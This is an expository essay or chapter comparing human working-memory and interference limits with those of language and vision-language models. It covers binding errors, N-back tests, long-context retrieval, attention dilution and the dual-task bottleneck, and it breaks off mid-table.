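Mistakes of that kind are examples of the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object when several are represented at once. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, square and circle, and represents a scene by adding up the features of its objects:

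| Scene | Red | Green | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square and green circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle and green square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two scenes have the same code, so no later processing can tell them apart. More objects make the problem worse. If four objects all have different colours and different shapes, the same totals fit 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different scenes. With eight objects, they fit 40,320 scenes.

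People make such errors when they have to judge a scene quickly. For instance, they may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle. Given more time, they avoid the mistake by attending to one object at a time.

A network could also avoid the problem with a separate unit for every combination of features. Ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 units instead of 20, and adding ten sizes and ten textures would raise the number to 10,000 instead of 40. Separate units also make it harder to generalise, because a network that learned that red squares are hot would have learned nothing about red triangles.

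In 2021 Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb and colleagues argued that working memory is so small because the mind represents different objects with shared features. Sharing features lets the mind apply what it has learned to new combinations, but it also makes objects interfere when the mind represents several at once. The paper's title, *No Coincidence, George*, is a reply to George Miller, who had suspected that the number seven recurred in different experiments by coincidence. Musslick and Cohen use the same kind of sharing to explain why people struggle to do several tasks at once.

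### A formula for the trade-off

In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), including Frankland and Webb, worked out how a similar trade-off would affect accuracy. In their model, a system sees several items and then one more, the probe. In the identification task, the probe is one of the earlier items, and the system has to say which. In the similarity task, which measures generalisation, the probe is new, and the system has to say which earlier item is closest to it.

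The system scores each item by its similarity to the probe and chooses an item with probability proportional to its score. In the simplest version, items within a set range of the probe score 1 and all others score 0. Let *b* be the fraction of all possible items that fall within this range.

With two items, identification is easy unless both are in range. The matching item always scores 1. The other item also scores 1 with probability *b*, in which case the system is right only half the time. The probability of a correct identification is therefore

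$$p_I = 1-\frac{b}{2}$$

In the similarity task, the scores help only if exactly one item is in range, which has a probability of 2*b*(1 − *b*). Otherwise the system has to guess, so the probability of a correct answer is

$$p_S = \frac{1}{2}+b(1-b)$$

A very narrow range makes identification nearly perfect but leaves similarity judgements at chance. As the range widens to *b* = 0.5, similarity accuracy rises to its maximum of 75 percent and identification accuracy falls to 75 percent. Both fall if the range widens further.

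With *n* items, more of them are likely to fall within range of the probe, and the probability of a correct identification becomes

$$p_I=\frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb}$$

| Number of items | Correct identification when b = 0.5 (%) | Correct identification when b = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 95 |
| 4 | 47 | 86 |
| 8 | 25 | 71 |

For large numbers of items, doubling the number roughly halves accuracy. But the formula does not imply a capacity of four in particular. If we define capacity as the largest number of items that a system can identify at least 70 percent of the time, it is two when *b* is 0.5, four when *b* is 0.23 and eight when *b* is 0.1. The system with a capacity of eight is worse at generalising, with only 59 percent accuracy on the two-item similarity task.

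Nurisso and colleagues also found the trade-off in trained networks. They trained an image network on photographs of birds to identify species and to judge which of two species was more closely related to a third. Giving more weight to the relatedness task improved those judgements but made identification worse. When they trained a much smaller network to judge similarity, it developed a limited range by itself.

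The result assumes that a system measures similarity imprecisely and chooses items in proportion to their scores. With perfect precision, the system could do both tasks almost perfectly. If it always chose the highest score, it could identify the matching item whenever that item scored even slightly above the rest. Nurisso and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not cover representations built by combining simpler parts, which are the subject of Frankland and Webb's argument. The formulas therefore show that treating things as similar conflicts with telling them apart, but they do not prove that reusable features must limit memory to a few objects.

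### Searching and counting in pictures

Researchers can test the argument without living neurons by using vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave four of these models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tasks that psychologists use to study human vision.

In one test, the models had to find a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model found it every time, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 percent with five objects and fell sharply as the number grew. People similarly spot a unique colour at once but need more time to find a combination of features, and they make more mistakes if they have to hurry.

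The models also counted up to 20 objects, and were very accurate up to about five but much less so from six onwards. People can tell how many objects they see without counting them one by one, up to roughly four to six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Interference predicts this, because the codes for similar objects overlap more, but identical objects might also make it harder for a model to keep track of which ones it has already counted.

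A third test separated interference from the number of objects more clearly. The models described scenes with different numbers of misleading combinations, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to report a yellow X. Descriptions contained more errors when a scene had more of these combinations, but also when it had more objects, so similarity was not the only cause.

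Campbell and colleagues gave GPT-4V a puzzle about pairs of coloured shapes. The model correctly reported all the features in 85 percent of cases when it saw every pair in one image, and in 100 percent when each pair had its own image. Only the number of objects it had to process together changed, while the model and the shapes stayed the same.

### Looking at one object at a time

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with about eight billion weights, produced when shown single coloured letters. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar vectors, as expected if the model reuses features across objects. When the model searched for a target, it attended more to objects that shared a feature with the target than to objects that shared none.

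They then trained two versions of the model. One gave only the final answer. The other first wrote down the coordinates, colour and shape of one object after another, which they call pointing. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly. When a scene contained several targets, which should have made the search easier, only the pointing version stayed accurate.

The difference was even clearer in counting. After training on scenes with up to 10 objects, the pointing version could count 11 to 15, while the accuracy of the version that gave only answers fell to zero. That version had evidently learned shortcuts that worked for the training scenes. The pointing version had also received more detailed training, on the position and features of every object, so looking at objects in turn may not explain the whole difference.

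Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. Molmo, a model whose developers had already trained it to point, shifted its internal attention to each object as it wrote that object's coordinates. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the model's attention to one object with its attention to another, the coordinates changed accordingly. A few attention heads in one layer produced most of this effect.

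Campbell and colleagues told their models to describe each object before giving a count, and the models still failed. Pointing may work better than describing because the coordinates tie each step to a particular place in the picture. But even the pointing version had difficulty counting objects in real photographs, and nobody has yet shown how to train this skill for visual tasks in general.

Newer models see much better than those in the 2024 tests. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time. But when a question counted as correct only if a model answered four versions of it correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 86 percent.

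Visual mistakes made up 73 percent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. Miscounting accounted for 23 percent, and misjudging positions, directions or paths for 31 percent. Extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on others. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its consistent score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. One possible reason is that reasoning in words does not make a model inspect each object separately.

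Counting is still a particular weakness for models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, and none could solve more than 27.5 percent of its counting questions, even with three attempts at each. The scores are low partly because the researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably. Three people had answered every remaining question correctly.

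These newer results do not establish that models still have a limit near five. Neither study reports how accuracy changes with the number of objects, and many of the errors have other causes, such as one object partly hiding another. Kelly and colleagues found that 173 of 303 counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one. Interference could produce such errors, but so could overlooking an object.

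### The N-back task

Researchers have also tested language models on N-back, a standard test of human working memory. A person sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, R, K, the last K is a match. The task gets harder as N grows, because the person must remember more letters in order and update them at every step.

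The usual score is *d′*, which compares how often someone reports real matches with how often they report false ones. A person who guesses scores 0. Someone who reports 69 percent of real matches and mistakes 31 percent of non-matches for matches scores about 1. With 84 and 16 percent, the score is about 2.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the N-back test to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They defined its capacity as the N at which *d′* falls to about 1, and found it to be 3. They noted that people's performance also drops markedly at 3. GPT-4 did much better, but they did not test it beyond 3-back.

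Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for the cause in very small transformers they trained on the task. As N grew, the smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, spread its attention over more letters and became less accurate. They proposed that transformers have trouble focusing on the right letter. Yet most of their slightly larger networks scored above 95 percent at every N they tried.

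Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raised the more basic objection that some models were doing the wrong task. The weakest models they tested gave answers that fitted 1-back when the instructions asked for 2-back. A person who did this would have misunderstood the instructions. GPT-3.5 and other models with middling performance tended to start correctly, then drift towards an easier task as their mistakes accumulated.

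The best model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, did not have this problem. It retrieved the correct letter 99 percent of the time in 2-back, 93 percent in 3-back, and 57 percent in 10-back. Its 10-back score rose to 72 percent after it was given worked examples of every easier version. Asking models to recite the last few letters at each step also improved their scores greatly, though Hu and Lewis point out that people would not have time to do this.

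GPT-3.5's apparent limit of three is therefore weak evidence about language models in general. But Llama evidently understood the task, and its accuracy also declined as N grew, so misunderstanding cannot fully explain the decline.

### Finding the right letter and misreading it

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) later found that models represent several items in overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly. This could explain the errors behind this decline, but so could Gong and Zhang's proposal that models attend to the wrong letter.

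*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compared the two explanations in 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. The most revealing trials contained lures, letters that match the current one but are in the wrong place. In a 2-back task with the letters R, T, K, R, the first R is a lure because it is three places back. The typical model incorrectly labeled 79 percent of trials with a lure next to the correct position as matches, compared with 4 percent of other non-matching trials.

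When the models missed a real match, their attention was usually in the right place. In 2-back, the attention heads that mattered most for the task attended elsewhere on only 16 percent of misses. With lures, these heads tended to attend to the lure because they attend to the current letter wherever it appeared earlier. But the models' internal activity also contained the information needed to reject the lure. A simple classifier could use that activity to tell real matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers separated them only slightly better than chance.

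Gong calls this a readout bottleneck. The information is present in the model, but other letters interfere when the model uses it to decide.

To test this explanation, Gong changed the models while they did the task. Making the most important heads focus more sharply typically raised *d′* by only 0.05. Partly erasing the identities of all the earlier letters except the correct one raised it by 0.60, while erasing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. In the largest model, removing the competing letters raised the 3-back score from 1.60 to 3.38. This is strong evidence that interference causes many of the errors. It is not a practical remedy, because the experimenter had to specify which letter to protect, and choosing that letter is much of the task's difficulty.

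Transformers can avoid these errors. Two-layer transformers trained by Gong and by Xiong and colleagues did the task almost perfectly, and Gong's did not get worse from 1-back to 6-back. The first layer can copy the letter from N places earlier into the current position, and the second can compare the two letters. General-purpose models have far more layers, but other letters still interfere with their answers.

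Frankland and Webb's argument could explain this, because a network that only does N-back can dedicate its representations to that task, while a general-purpose model has to use the same representations for many tasks. But nobody has yet shown that the small networks generalise less in exchange for their accuracy. Xiong and colleagues found that general-purpose models with better working memory also did better on standard tests of ability, the opposite of what a simple trade-off would suggest. More capable models may have enough extra capacity to improve at both. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that interference also builds up over long inputs.

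### Whether the limit has to be near four

Computation does not require a limit of about four items. In Wang and colleagues' memory tests, language models repeated lists of twenty digits without a mistake. Llama 3.1 could often retrieve a letter from ten places back, and small transformers did N-back with no decline in performance. Nurisso and colleagues' formula allows a capacity of two, four, eight or more, depending on how broadly the system generalises.

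Some limit on how many objects can be held at once is much harder to avoid for a system that represents objects with the same reusable features, has limited precision and processes everything in one look. The limit is a design trade-off, because each of these conditions can be changed but every change has a drawback. Using a separate code for every combination of features takes more units and makes learning harder to transfer. Greater precision probably requires a larger or less noisy network. Looking at objects one by one keeps the reusable features but takes more time.

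People use the last of these remedies when they count a crowd or search a shelf, but it works only while the objects are in view. After that, a person has to rely on the few they remember, unless they wrote something down. A language model, however, can go back to anything in its context window, and its errors come mostly from using that information badly.

Biology may still explain why the human number is about four. The number could reflect the noise and limited precision of neurons, which people share with crows and monkeys. Those animals have similar capacities. Alternatively, four could be a good compromise between recognising new things as similar to old ones and keeping track of several things at once, for any animal that has to do both. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how broadly each species generalises and check whether that predicts its capacity.

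## Interference between memories and the limits of long contexts

Someone who has just changed their phone number may keep giving out the old one. Psychologists call this proactive interference, when older information gets in the way of recalling newer information. A year later, the same person may struggle to recall the old number because of retroactive interference, when newer information, here the new number, comes to mind instead.

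Psychologists learned much of what they know about both kinds of interference by having volunteers memorise lists. Barnes and Underwood's volunteers showed retroactive interference when they lost about half of their first list of word pairs after learning a second. In 1957 Benton Underwood drew attention to proactive interference, where earlier learning disrupts memory for later material. He compared published experiments in which people recalled a list a day after learning it. People who had never learned such a list before remembered about three-quarters of it, while those who had already learned many lists remembered only about a quarter. Much of the forgetting that psychologists had blamed on the passing of time therefore came from the earlier lists.

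Interference can occur without any loss of stored information, so it can affect a language model that still has everything in its context window. This problem differs from the loss of old skills through training because the model's weights do not change as it reads.

### Reporting the latest value

In *Unable to Forget*, Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun adapted the list experiments to language models. The task resembles reading a hospital log in which a patient's blood pressure is 120, then 128, then 125, and reporting the last value. The test mixed updates for up to 46 categories, such as visual art and tools. The prompt named the categories before and after the updates, so the model only had to find the last entry for each.

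With three updates per category, the medium-sized and large models answered perfectly. Accuracy then fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so a model that lost 20 percentage points between 4 and 20 updates would lose about 20 more between 20 and 100. At 400 updates per category, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero, while the large ones still did fairly well. When models were wrong, they often gave an earlier value from the right category. The tests ended in May 2025, so all of these models are now old.

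More updates also make the log longer, which might have caused the decline, so Wang and Sun kept the log the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right about two categories but scored under 5 percent when it had to report all 46. Length alone cannot explain this difference, but the number of old values per category was also the same in both conditions, and giving 46 answers may be harder than giving two for other reasons. A more direct test would keep the length fixed and replace some of the old values with unrelated text.

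Telling the models late in the log to forget all earlier updates to a category raised accuracy only slightly, by less than 10 points at 100 updates. The errors then clustered around values just before the instruction, so it may have drawn attention to the entries it was meant to suppress. Models that correctly stated that the answer was at the end of the log did no better.

Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting an invented question and answer that made the earlier updates look like part of a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had previously done with 30 to 45. The models could evidently disregard old material to some extent, but a plain instruction was not enough to make them do it.

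People seem to handle interference better than the models do. Wang and Sun cite earlier experiments in which volunteers dropped outdated information when told to, and in which more interference did little further harm after a certain point. They still compare the models' limit to human working memory, because both people and models have trouble with competing information and larger models resist it better.

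### Which memory wins

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested that comparison by giving each model the same kind of log, with between 3 and 300 values in each of 46 categories. Some questions asked for the first value in a category, which tests retroactive interference, and others asked for the last, which tests proactive interference. The two kinds of question are equally hard in one respect, since a category with 300 values contains 299 wrong answers to either one.

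Across 39 models, average accuracy on the first value was 93.9 percent with 3 values per category, 72.9 percent with 100 and 24.6 percent with 300. Accuracy on the last value started at about the same level but fell to 3 percent. Chattaraj and Raj scored each model by the area under its accuracy curve, with a maximum of about 188. Every model scored higher on first values than on last ones, but the size of the gap varied widely.

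| Model | Score for first values | Score for last values |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 176.9 | 118.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |

When people are tested soon after learning a second list, the new associations usually disrupt memory of the first list more than the old associations disrupt memory of the second.

The claim that similar memories interfere is too vague to establish a limit shared by people and models, because almost any system that looks things up by similarity will sometimes return a similar item instead of the right one. If competition between similar items were the only cause of errors, the first and last values would be equally hard to recall, because each competes with the same number of items. Something else must favour recent items in people and early items in models, so the two may share the competition but not the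 mechanism that determines which item is recalled.

In models, the deciding factor may be the advantage attention gives to early tokens, which Chowdhury found even in untrained networks. Chattaraj and Raj favour this explanation but did not examine the models' attention. The near-balance in Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that a model can largely overcome any such advantage.

The contrast with people is less certain than the 39-to-0 result suggests. Chattaraj and Raj did not test people, and they acknowledge that extensive earlier learning can make proactive interference the stronger kind in humans too. A model that has read 299 outdated values may be more like Underwood's experienced volunteers than like people who have learned two lists.

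Some of the models' scores also look odd. For example, o1's score of 22.0 is what a model would get by answering perfectly with 3 values per category and failing completely with 10 or more. Since o1 could recall first values perfectly among 300, such a sudden collapse may have a cause other than interference. Of all the errors on last values, 42.5 percent were failures to produce any value, and 56.1 percent were other values from the same category.

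Chattaraj and Raj also report that larger models recalled first values better but did not recall last values significantly better. They conclude that the two kinds of interference have different causes. However, they had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, and they assigned GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its family, the same 2.5 trillion weights as GPT-5. The weak correlation between the two scores is better evidence for their conclusion because it does not depend on those estimates.

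### How near matches dilute attention

The arithmetic of attention shows how rivals can drown out an answer that is still in the window. Suppose the relevant entry scores *g* points higher than each of *n* near matches. Its softmax share of the attention is then

$$a=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n}=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-g}}$$

| Number of near matches | Share when g = 0 (%) | Share when g = 2 (%) | Share when g = 5 (%) | Share when g = 10 (%) |
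|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 88 | 99 | over 99.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 42 | 94 | over 99.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 60 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 13 | 96 |

If the relevant entry's attention score is 2 higher than the score of each of 100 near matches, each near match gets less than 1 percent of the attention, but together they get 93 percent. The relevant entry gets the other 7 percent, more than any single near match, but it contributes little to the average that attention outputs.

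A larger gap in scores solves the problem, and the gap can grow slowly as the context gets longer. To keep half of the attention, the relevant entry must score ln *n* higher than *n* other entries, which is 6.9 points for a thousand entries and 13.8 for a million. But near matches are hard to separate. Two blood pressure readings, for example, have the same label and similar values, and may differ only in their position in the log.

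Irrelevant text can also dilute attention if there is enough of it. If a million unrelated tokens each score 10 points below the relevant one, together they receive 98 percent of the attention. At 20 points below, they receive only 0.2 percent. A model with a longer window therefore has to separate relevant from irrelevant text more sharply to perform as well as it did with a shorter one.

Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, explains Wang and Sun's results with the case with no gap, where all the values for a category get equal attention and the chance of retrieving the last of *n* values is 1/*n*. This would give 33 percent accuracy with three values, but the larger models scored 100 percent. Accuracy would also fall to a tenth of its previous level with each tenfold increase in the number of values, whereas in Wang and Sun's results it fell by a fixed number of points.

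A moderate gap fits better. The formula then gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of *n*, starting near 100 percent and almost straight in the middle. This is only a rough explanation, because a model combines many attention heads over many layers, and no single share of attention determines its answer. In Gong's N-back experiments, errors also occurred when attention was mostly in the right place.

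### What current models do with a million tokens

A model that accepts a million tokens may not be able to use them all. Researchers have studied this problem since context windows were much smaller.

In their "lost in the middle" experiments, Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the beginning or end of a text better than information in between. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy fell by more than 30 percent when the relevant passage was in the middle. The models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3, which are now several generations old. In many earlier tests, longer texts also came with harder questions, so in 2025 the database company Chroma kept the difficulty constant and changed only the length. Performance still varied with length in 18 models.

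*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. The researchers scored each model by its average performance over all lengths up to a limit, giving more weight to longer texts. Raising the limit from 128,000 to a million tokens lowered the overall score by an average of 24.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5 percent, and one version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5 percent. Some of the loss occurred because the researchers cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model's window.

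The decline also depended on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 98.3 out of 100 at learning a task from examples in the prompt, but its score for retrieving one of several similar items fell from 85.0 to 49.7. The 49.7 average includes the shorter texts, so the average beyond 128,000 tokens must have been lower, at about 45. This difference between tasks fits the arithmetic of attention, because many examples of the same task can all contribute to the right answer, while attention to similar items in a retrieval task distracts from the right one.

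Models released since then are much better at the same kind of retrieval. In the usual test, MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the response to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* give the following scores.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens (%) | 512,000 to a million tokens (%) |
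|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) cautions against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, because companies use different settings. The changes in each company's own scores are more informative, and both are very large. Muse Spark's score rose from 55.5 to 98.1 percent from one version to the next.

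So a model can now find the right one of eight similar items in a million tokens of text. Models can evidently learn to keep large amounts of irrelevant text from diluting their attention. But Wang and Sun's logs contain hundreds of similar items, and these scores do not show that the newest models could handle that many.

Tasks that require several connected steps are harder. In GraphWalks, a model is given a long list of links between points and must find, for example, which points it can reach in a certain number of steps. Agentpedia reports that, according to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On an easier version, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens. In the harder version, an error in one step can cause errors in the next, so even a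 small chance of missing a link at each step leads to a larger chance of a wrong answer.

Models can also stop making good use of their context window while most of it is still free. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four leading models as they searched for answers to difficult questions. As text accumulated, the models gave up or submitted wrong answers that they were unsure of, long before the window was full. Methods that kept the context shorter helped mainly by getting the models to continue searching, so the failure was partly a lack of persistence. It is part of the wider decline in AI agents' performance over long tasks.

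### Keeping everything or keeping a summary

A transformer keeps a record of every token, and in a long text this record takes up a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each layer stores 2,000 numbers per token at two bytes per number. Each token then needs 240 kilobytes, and a million tokens need 240 gigabytes. The amount of computation grows even faster. If the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion.

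A network with a fixed-size memory avoids both costs. It updates the same set of numbers after every token, so the millionth token takes no more work than the first. But, as with the seven-digit strings, it cannot repeat more different strings than its memory has states. Jelassi and colleagues turn this into a minimum size. To repeat at least half of the *D*^*L* possible strings correctly, the memory needs at least half that many states. In bits, this is

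$$\log_2|S|\;\ge\;L\log_2 D-1$$

Each random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits to store. A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers has 32,000 bits, enough for about 2,000 of these tokens. Beyond roughly that length, the memory must get most strings wrong, however well the designers train it.

By the same calculation, a million random tokens contain 15.6 million bits, so the minimum is about 2 megabytes, far less than the 240 gigabytes in the example above. The transformer's extra storage makes the text easy to use, because the model can look up each token's record when it processes any later token. A fixed-size memory might have enough room for a text but still be unable to retrieve it.

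Experiments by Jelassi and colleagues suggest that networks with a fixed-size memory are worse than transformers at copying and retrieving information from their input. The researchers trained networks to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer strings. The fixed-memory networks' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually. In another test, models had to find a number in a phone book included in the prompt. Pythia, a family of transformers, did far better than similarly sized versions of Mamba, which has a fixed memory, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text.

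A model that keeps its whole context can still confuse passages that look alike. The transformers copied a string by looking in the original for the last few characters they had written, then writing whatever came next there. This method becomes ambiguous when a sequence appears twice in the original. If "river" and "rival" both appear, matching "riv" leaves two possible continuations. Copying failed when the repeated sequences were too long for the models to tell the two places apart.

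Choosing between the two memories is therefore a trade-off. A growing memory avoids the limit on fixed ones, but it needs more storage and computation as it grows, and it holds more items that could be retrieved by mistake. A fixed memory can also do well on ordinary text if it keeps the right parts, because much of that text is predictable or unimportant.

### Forgetting on purpose

Xie's *Learning to Forget* describes SleepGate, a method meant to give a transformer the advantages of both designs. It is inspired by how the sleeping brain weakens connections and replays memories. The full design would periodically merge or delete old entries, but the version Xie tested only makes them less prominent.

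The method first flags an entry as outdated when a later entry seems to concern the same thing. A small network then gives every entry a retention score *r* between 0 and 1, and the model adds 5 ln *r* to that entry's attention score. An entry with *r* = 1 is unaffected, while *r* = 0.01 lowers the attention score by about 23, which cuts the entry's influence to about a ten-billionth of what it was. Although the method is named after sleep, it needs only a second pass through the model with the adjusted scores, not a long offline phase.

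Xie tested SleepGate on a four-layer transformer with 793,344 weights, about ten thousand times smaller than the eight-billion-weight models in many of the other studies. The data were artificial sequences in which one item received between 1 and 30 values.

| Number of values | SleepGate, correct (%) | SleepGate, outdated value (%) | Ordinary transformer, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
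| 2 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 73.5 | 23.5 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 30.5 | 55.5 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 16.5 | 62.0 | 2.5 |

The comparison with the ordinary transformer means little. That model had barely learned the task, since it was right only 8 percent of the time even when there was a single value and so no interference. SleepGate had the same number of passes through the training data, but its training also explicitly rewarded retrieving the current value and labelled the outdated ones. It might have done better because of this extra guidance rather than because it forgot outdated values.

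Xie suggests that SleepGate's own decline at 30 values may occur because the small influence left to each of the 29 outdated entries adds up. But if each had a retention score of 0.01, their combined influence would be negligible. At a score of 0.5, each would keep about 3 percent of its influence, and the 29 together would almost match the correct entry. The gate had probably stopped identifying which values were outdated, the other likely cause Xie gives. Xie's theoretical argument that the method can prevent the decline assumes that the gate identifies outdated entries reliably, which the experiment shows is hard even with simple data.

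Forgetting is useful here only because every question is about the latest value. In the example with a gap of 2, deleting 99 of 100 near matches would raise the relevant entry's share of attention from 7 to 88 percent. But a system that deleted every outdated value would fail completely on Chattaraj and Raj's questions about the first value. Whoever decides what to delete has to guess which questions will come later. A doctor may need the patient's current blood pressure or the reading on arrival, and a lawyer may need the original terms of a contract as well as the amended ones.

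A system with ample storage can keep old information where it does not interfere with current work. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, used to make room in a full context window by condensing earlier work into a summary, and each round could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an option for the model to keep notes and search its earlier windows. With this option, old text dilutes attention only when the model looks it up. A search can still return an outdated requirement along with the current one, so the model has to distinguish between them, but it has much less competing text to sort through.

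Interference results from a design trade-off, since the task does not require it. A few lines of code could store the latest value under each category's name and answer all of Wang and Sun's questions correctly, regardless of the number of updates. But someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a category. A memory that works by similarity can also answer questions nobody planned for, such as what the patient's blood pressure was just before she fainted, but it sometimes retrieves a similar item instead of the right one.

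People also retrieve memories by similarity, so letting outdated ones fade would help them even if brain tissue never wore out. The experiments in which volunteers dropped old information on request suggest that some human forgetting serves this purpose. But forgetting is far from precise, since people also forget things they are about to need.

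## Why people do one demanding task at a time

Tasks can interfere with each other, just as memories can. Most people can walk while they talk, but few can plan a shopping list while multiplying 47 by 86 in their heads. The brain has billions of neurons working in parallel, so it isn't obvious why it can't do both at once.

### The delay between two simple tasks

When someone does two demanding tasks together, they slow down or make errors. Psychologists call this the dual-task bottleneck, and it occurs even with tasks that seem easy. In a typical experiment, a volunteer hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. A moment later, a letter appears and the volunteer presses the matching key. The shorter the gap between the tone and the letter, the longer the key press takes, while the answer to the tone often takes about as long as usual. Telford, who demonstrated the effect in 1931, named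 it the psychological refractory period, after the brief time when a neuron that has just fired is harder to trigger again.

Pashler (1994) reviewed decades of these experiments in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*. The delay appears when people respond with a hand and the voice, a hand and a foot, or a hand and the eyes, and when one signal is a sound and the other a light, so a shortage of hands or eyes can't explain it. Surprise can't explain it either, at least when people have to choose between responses, because the delay also appears when the gap between the signals is always the same. The delay almost vanishes when people can ignore the first signal.

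Pashler proposes that people can perceive two signals at once but choose only one response at a time. Suppose that, in each task, perceiving the signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and carrying it out takes 100. A person finishes choosing the first response 300 milliseconds after the first signal and cannot start choosing the second until then.

| Gap between signals (ms) | Wait before the second choice (ms) | Time to respond to the second signal (ms) |
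|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 400 |
| 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 150 | 550 |

The model predicts that when the gap between the two signals is under 200 milliseconds, each millisecond cut from it adds a millisecond to the second response time. Many experiments come close to this. The model also predicts that with a gap of 50 milliseconds, a fainter second signal that took 50 milliseconds longer to perceive would not delay the second response, because the extra time would fall within the wait. Pashler considers the case for a bottleneck in choosing actions fairly strong, and thinks the bottleneck probably affects memory retrieval too.

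The delay doesn't prove that the mind has only one mechanism for choosing. Meyer and Kieras's *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) reproduced the reaction times with computer models in which people can apply separate sets of rules at once. Pashler also allowed that people might take tasks in turn as a strategy, if the tasks would otherwise disrupt each other.

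### A scarce processor or a way to prevent collisions

In the 1970s, psychologists began to distinguish automatic processes, which run without effort, from controlled ones, which need attention. The standard example is the Stroop test, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour. According to *Cognitive Control* (Cohen, 2017), researchers explained the results by treating reading the word as automatic and naming the ink colour as controlled. They also made the more controversial claim that all controlled processes rely on one central mechanism with limited capacity, much as the programs on an old computer shared a single processor.

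A central processor would explain why people do demanding tasks one at a time, but not why a brain with so many neurons would have only one such processor. Musslick and Cohen object that most general theories of cognition assume this limit rather than explain it. In their account, the brain uses control, which directs processing towards the current goal, to prevent interference between tasks that share internal representations. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, argue that limiting processing is the purpose of control, whereas older theories treat the limit as a weakness of the control system.

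Traffic lights at a crossroads work similarly. They let cars through from one road at a time, but a second set of lights would not let more through, because the roads share the same patch of ground.

### Naming a colour while pointing to a word

A variation on the Stroop test shows how two tasks can interfere with each other even when they seem to have nothing in common. Suppose the word GREEN appears in red ink, and a volunteer has to name the ink colour aloud while pointing to the word GREEN on a list. The first task requires a spoken response to a colour and the second a hand movement in response to a word, so they use different inputs and outputs.

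In the networks that Musslick, Cohen and their colleagues study, a signal for the current task switches on the internal representation and the output that the task needs.

| Task | Representation switched on | Output switched on |
|---|---|---|
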